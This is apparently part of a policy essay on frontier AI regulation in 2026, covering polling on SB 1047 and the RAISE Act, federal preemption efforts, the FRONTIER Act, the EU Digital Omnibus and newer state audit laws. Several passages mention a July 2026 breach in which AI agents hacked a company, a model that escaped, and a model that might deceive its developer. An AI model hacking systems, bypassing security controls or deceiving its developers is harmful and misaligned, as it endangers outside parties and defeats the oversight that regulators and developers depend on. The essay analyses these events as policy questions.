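Polls on frontier AI laws usually find large majorities in favour, and supporters of the laws paid for several of them. *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) came from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), the advocacy group that commissioned the 2023 YouGov poll on extinction. Economic Security Project Action, which released *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), co-sponsored that bill. Shelter (2025) reported his own firm's figures for New York in *NEW POLL* and called them "a political opportunity".

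Two later polls asked about AI more generally. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) covers one by the MassINC Polling Group. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, published the other as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2024 | 1,000 California voters | Support for SB 1047, after arguments for and against | 59% for, 20% against |
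| Economic Security Project Action, September 2024 | Registered voters across the US | Whether Newsom should sign SB 1047 | 80% yes |
| Shelter, June 2025 | New Yorkers | Support for the RAISE Act | 84% for, 8% against |
| GBH, July 2026 | Massachusetts voters | A commission to help regulate AI companies | About 75% for |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How important it is that government keeps AI under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |

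The two polls on SB 1047 were taken ten weeks apart, and their results differ by 21 points. AIPI's respondents read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that critics feared the law would hit small and open-source developers hardest. Reading both sides may have lowered support, but the polls also covered different populations, one Californian and the other national. Among Republicans, 44 percent were in favour and 33 percent against. AIPI's *New Poll* gives a margin of error of 5.2 points, compared with about 3 for a simple random sample of 1,000, so small differences between groups mean little.

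AIPI responded to complaints about its wording by writing another poll with an economist who opposed SB 1047. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, more than six in ten respondents still supported the bill, so slanted questions don't explain the majority. But people who first hear of a bill from a pollster can sincerely support it and soon forget it.

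Shelter's 84 percent figure needs more care because advocates can easily quote it in support of the final Act. His poll described an earlier bill that would have made companies test their models for catastrophic risks before releasing them, whereas the final Act makes them describe and follow their own frameworks. The poll is better evidence that Hochul weakened a popular bill than that New Yorkers like the final Act.

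Support for AI rules also does not always mean support for state rules. In Bold Decision's *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024) of 1,005 likely voters, 51 percent said the federal government would best handle safe AI development, and 25 percent said the states would. A voter could consistently support SB 1047 and want Congress to replace it with a good national law.

### What voters care about

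Leicht's objection was that people support AI safety when a pollster raises it but don't bring it up themselves. Gallup tests this by asking Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that in February 2026, 29 percent named government, the most common answer, followed by immigration, the economy and inflation.

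By the midterm elections in November, AI had become an electoral issue. An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Voters also approved restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots, a much stronger sign of support than agreeing with a pollster's statement.

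But much of this anger has little to do with frontier safety. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports that 65 percent of the 1,000 adults they surveyed in August opposed a data centre in their community. Asked to explain why in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, a category that includes much more than concern about catastrophe.

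The exit polls also mentioned the issue to voters by name, so they don't fully answer Leicht's objection. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue". A pre-election poll in Wisconsin ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

Questions about particular risks relate more closely to what the laws cover. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026, reposted in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Democrats were more likely to see a high risk of extinction (40 percent) than Republicans (24 percent). The third of the country with this view is a minority, though much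 larger than a small elite, and these answers came three months after AI agents had hacked a well-known company.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Asked which party would handle it better, 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that people under 30 were more worried than those over 60. The charge that only an elite cares about AI is therefore out of date, though it was more accurate in 2023.

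### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists as the first in a series of setbacks for the industry. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise on a shorter ban collapsed. Many objections were about children's safety online and musicians' control over their voices. The vote showed that senators would not suspend every kind of state AI law at once, but it took place before SB 53 passed and so was not a vote on that law.

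President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objections of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

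In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would displace conflicting state rules such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC had no power to displace state rules.

The pressure worked in Colorado without a court ruling. Colorado's 2024 law addressed discrimination by AI systems rather than catastrophic risk. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on consumer notices. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Evidently, a state may give up much of a law just because defending it looks expensive or uncertain. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are harder to attack because they regulate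 fewer companies, some of which support them.

The usual argument for preemption, that companies must follow many different state laws, is also weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because the two differ little. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the RAISE Act "harmonizes directly with existing rules". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

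#### The FRONTIER Act

A more serious threat came from a bill that would also create federal duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. It would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

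Those are the subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Even if the word "new" meant that existing duties stayed in place, California could not have fixed its reporting rule after the Hugging Face breach while the ban lasted. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

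Obernolte's own voters seem to have disliked his approach, according to *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026). Tech Oversight Project, which commissioned the poll, campaigns against the technology industry.

After the midterms, Trahan changed the bill's direction. Her November outline proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one does. If Congress required developers to report incidents within seven days, New York's 72-hour limit would stand, but the federal limit would replace California's 15-day one. Laws that differ in kind are harder to compare. California protects whistleblowers and New York registers developers, so somebody would have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

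According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting. It would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

She would still need Republican votes. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, but ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, and overriding a veto by Trump takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. With those Democratic majorities, a Republican bill that simply abolished the state laws would also have little chance before 2029. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, expected some movement but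 doubted that it would be comprehensive.

Both laws have survived, though partly because Congress could not agree on an alternative. People who defend state authority over AI are not always defending these two laws in particular. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association wants states to keep control of how people use AI, while Washington oversees risks of national and international scope. Fiefia also considers catastrophic risks a federal job. Under that division, states would hand over frontier safety first, provided Congress had passed a law to cover it.

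#### Industry money

Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but cannot coordinate with candidates, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic put $20 million into an opposing group. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that the committees favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. That fits the polls, but Democrats did well almost everywhere, so most results are weak evidence about the effect of AI money alone.

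The spending weakens one version of the elite argument because, although philanthropists paid for much of the 2023 safety movement, very rich people were funding both sides by 2026.

### What Europe postponed

The EU delayed much of the AI Act in 2026 but not the duties for general-purpose models. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the rules, came into force on 27 July. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products already covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

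The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Commission proposed the high-risk rules in 2021, before the 2023 surge of concern, while the duties for models with systemic risk took shape at its height. If concern about frontier safety had been short-lived, one would expect the newer duties to have been delayed rather than the high-risk rules.

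Practical considerations could also explain why the Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not the frontier duties. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, whereas frontier developers already had the Code of Practice. The high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of European businesses, while only a few companies, most of them American, build models with systemic risk. European politicians therefore had more constituents asking them to delay the high-risk rules than the frontier duties. The Omnibus shows that the frontier duties were not the easiest rules to give up, but it doesn't show that governments were determined to keep them.

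### What legislators have added

Illinois's SB 315 now requires independent audits, which California and New York left out of their laws. A large developer that operates in all three states will therefore need an outsider to check its work. If it uses one framework everywhere, the audit will also benefit people in California and New York.

Staff who analysed SB 53 had worried that qualified auditors were scarce. Two Californian laws of September 2026 could help supply them. SB 813 requires a state agency to write rules for independent organisations that verify whether AI systems meet laws and standards. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, Mondaq explains, these auditors must meet requirements on independence and transparency and keep their records for at least ten years. Connecticut and Virginia have similar verification schemes. But neither Californian law, as Mondaq describes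 it, requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

South Korea's parliament passed an AI framework act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks, which goes further than California's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

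Other proposals are less certain. A Massachusetts bill would require major developers to write safety frameworks and would set up a commission to consider third-party audits. Fiefia withdrew a Utah bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers earlier in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it. In October the California senator Josh Becker proposed the Frontier AI Safety Act. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that the act would make major developers spend a set share of their research on safety, publish the amount and submit to independent verification.

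SB 53 does not appear to have changed. California's legislature finished its session on 31 August, six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. According to Pho, Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, ten days before that deadline, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The description of the conduct to be monitored closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it would not obviously cover a model that deceived its developer without harming an outsider, so it would fill only part of the gap.

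In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company and thinks the extra costs could form a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI itself warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that start-ups often could not. The objection would be serious if the new duties applied to everyone, but legislators could exempt smaller developers, as they did from most of SB 53's duties. Kimura also accepts that a rule can help OpenAI and still be necessary.

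The timing may reflect self-interest. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach and had already begun to improve its security, so a legal requirement would cost it little extra and would bind its rivals. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

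OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode said this "seems kinda like normal federalism", but he welcomed OpenAI's request because many policymakers do not realise that a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI's motives would matter less if legislators accepted its offer, but they did not in 2026.

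### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The promise of an auditor goes beyond anything SB 53 requires, but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax", described the signatories as policing themselves.

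The Biden White House's voluntary commitments set a poor precedent, because most of the companies that made them gave outsiders no way to check whether they were protecting model weights as promised. If the new auditors' reports remain private, outsiders will again be unable to check compliance. The accord does show that even an administration hostile to regulation felt it had to offer something. With no binding federal law on frontier safety, the accord is most of what the federal government has offered.

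### A second wave of concern

The events of 2026 make it hard to tell whether all this activity reflects lasting concern from 2023. A new alarm, which began with Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 and grew after the July breach, could have led to tighter regulation on its own. Legislators who had never heard of the Bletchley summit could have reacted to a rogue AI attack in the same way.

Suppose a shocking breach leads to new proposals with a probability of 0.9 if commitment was already durable and 0.8 if it was shallow (as before, these numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so new proposals would raise the probability of durable commitment only from 50 to 53 percent. Measures already under way before the alarm are much better evidence.

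| Development | Under way before the July 2026 breach? |
|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes, since February 2025 |
| South Korea's framework act | Yes, already in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably, because the legislature normally finishes its session in May |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes as a draft, but Trahan rewrote it in November |
| Massachusetts bill | Probably, because it was ready for debate by 20 July |
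| OpenAI's request to California | No |
| Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act | No |

California's auditor laws are the clearest evidence that concern lasted, since their sponsors introduced them when official interest was near its lowest. Illinois's vote is weaker evidence because it came after the alarm over Mythos began in April. The proposals that respond most directly to loss of control came after the breach, as did the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members who want to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction.

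Defenders of the earlier laws can answer that officials responding to a new alarm write better rules when they have existing laws to build on. The content of the proposals supports this. OpenAI asked for specific changes to an existing statute, and the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold and main subjects come from the state laws. Because SB 53 defined a reportable incident, an official could tell legislators in August that the breach fell outside the definition, which showed them what to fix. In Europe, the AI Office could send its first formal questions that month because the AI Act had already given it that power.

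There is less evidence that the laws made the response faster. California had the most developed law in force and did not amend it before the session ended. Its attorney general sued under statutes that any state might have, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August although Alabama had no frontier law. The European questions followed a date fixed in 2024, so officials might well have sent them even if no model had escaped. The earlier laws gave the second wave its vocabulary and a list of things to fix. Whether they also sped it up will depend on what California's legislators do in 2027, when they return with OpenAI's request and Becker's proposal before them.
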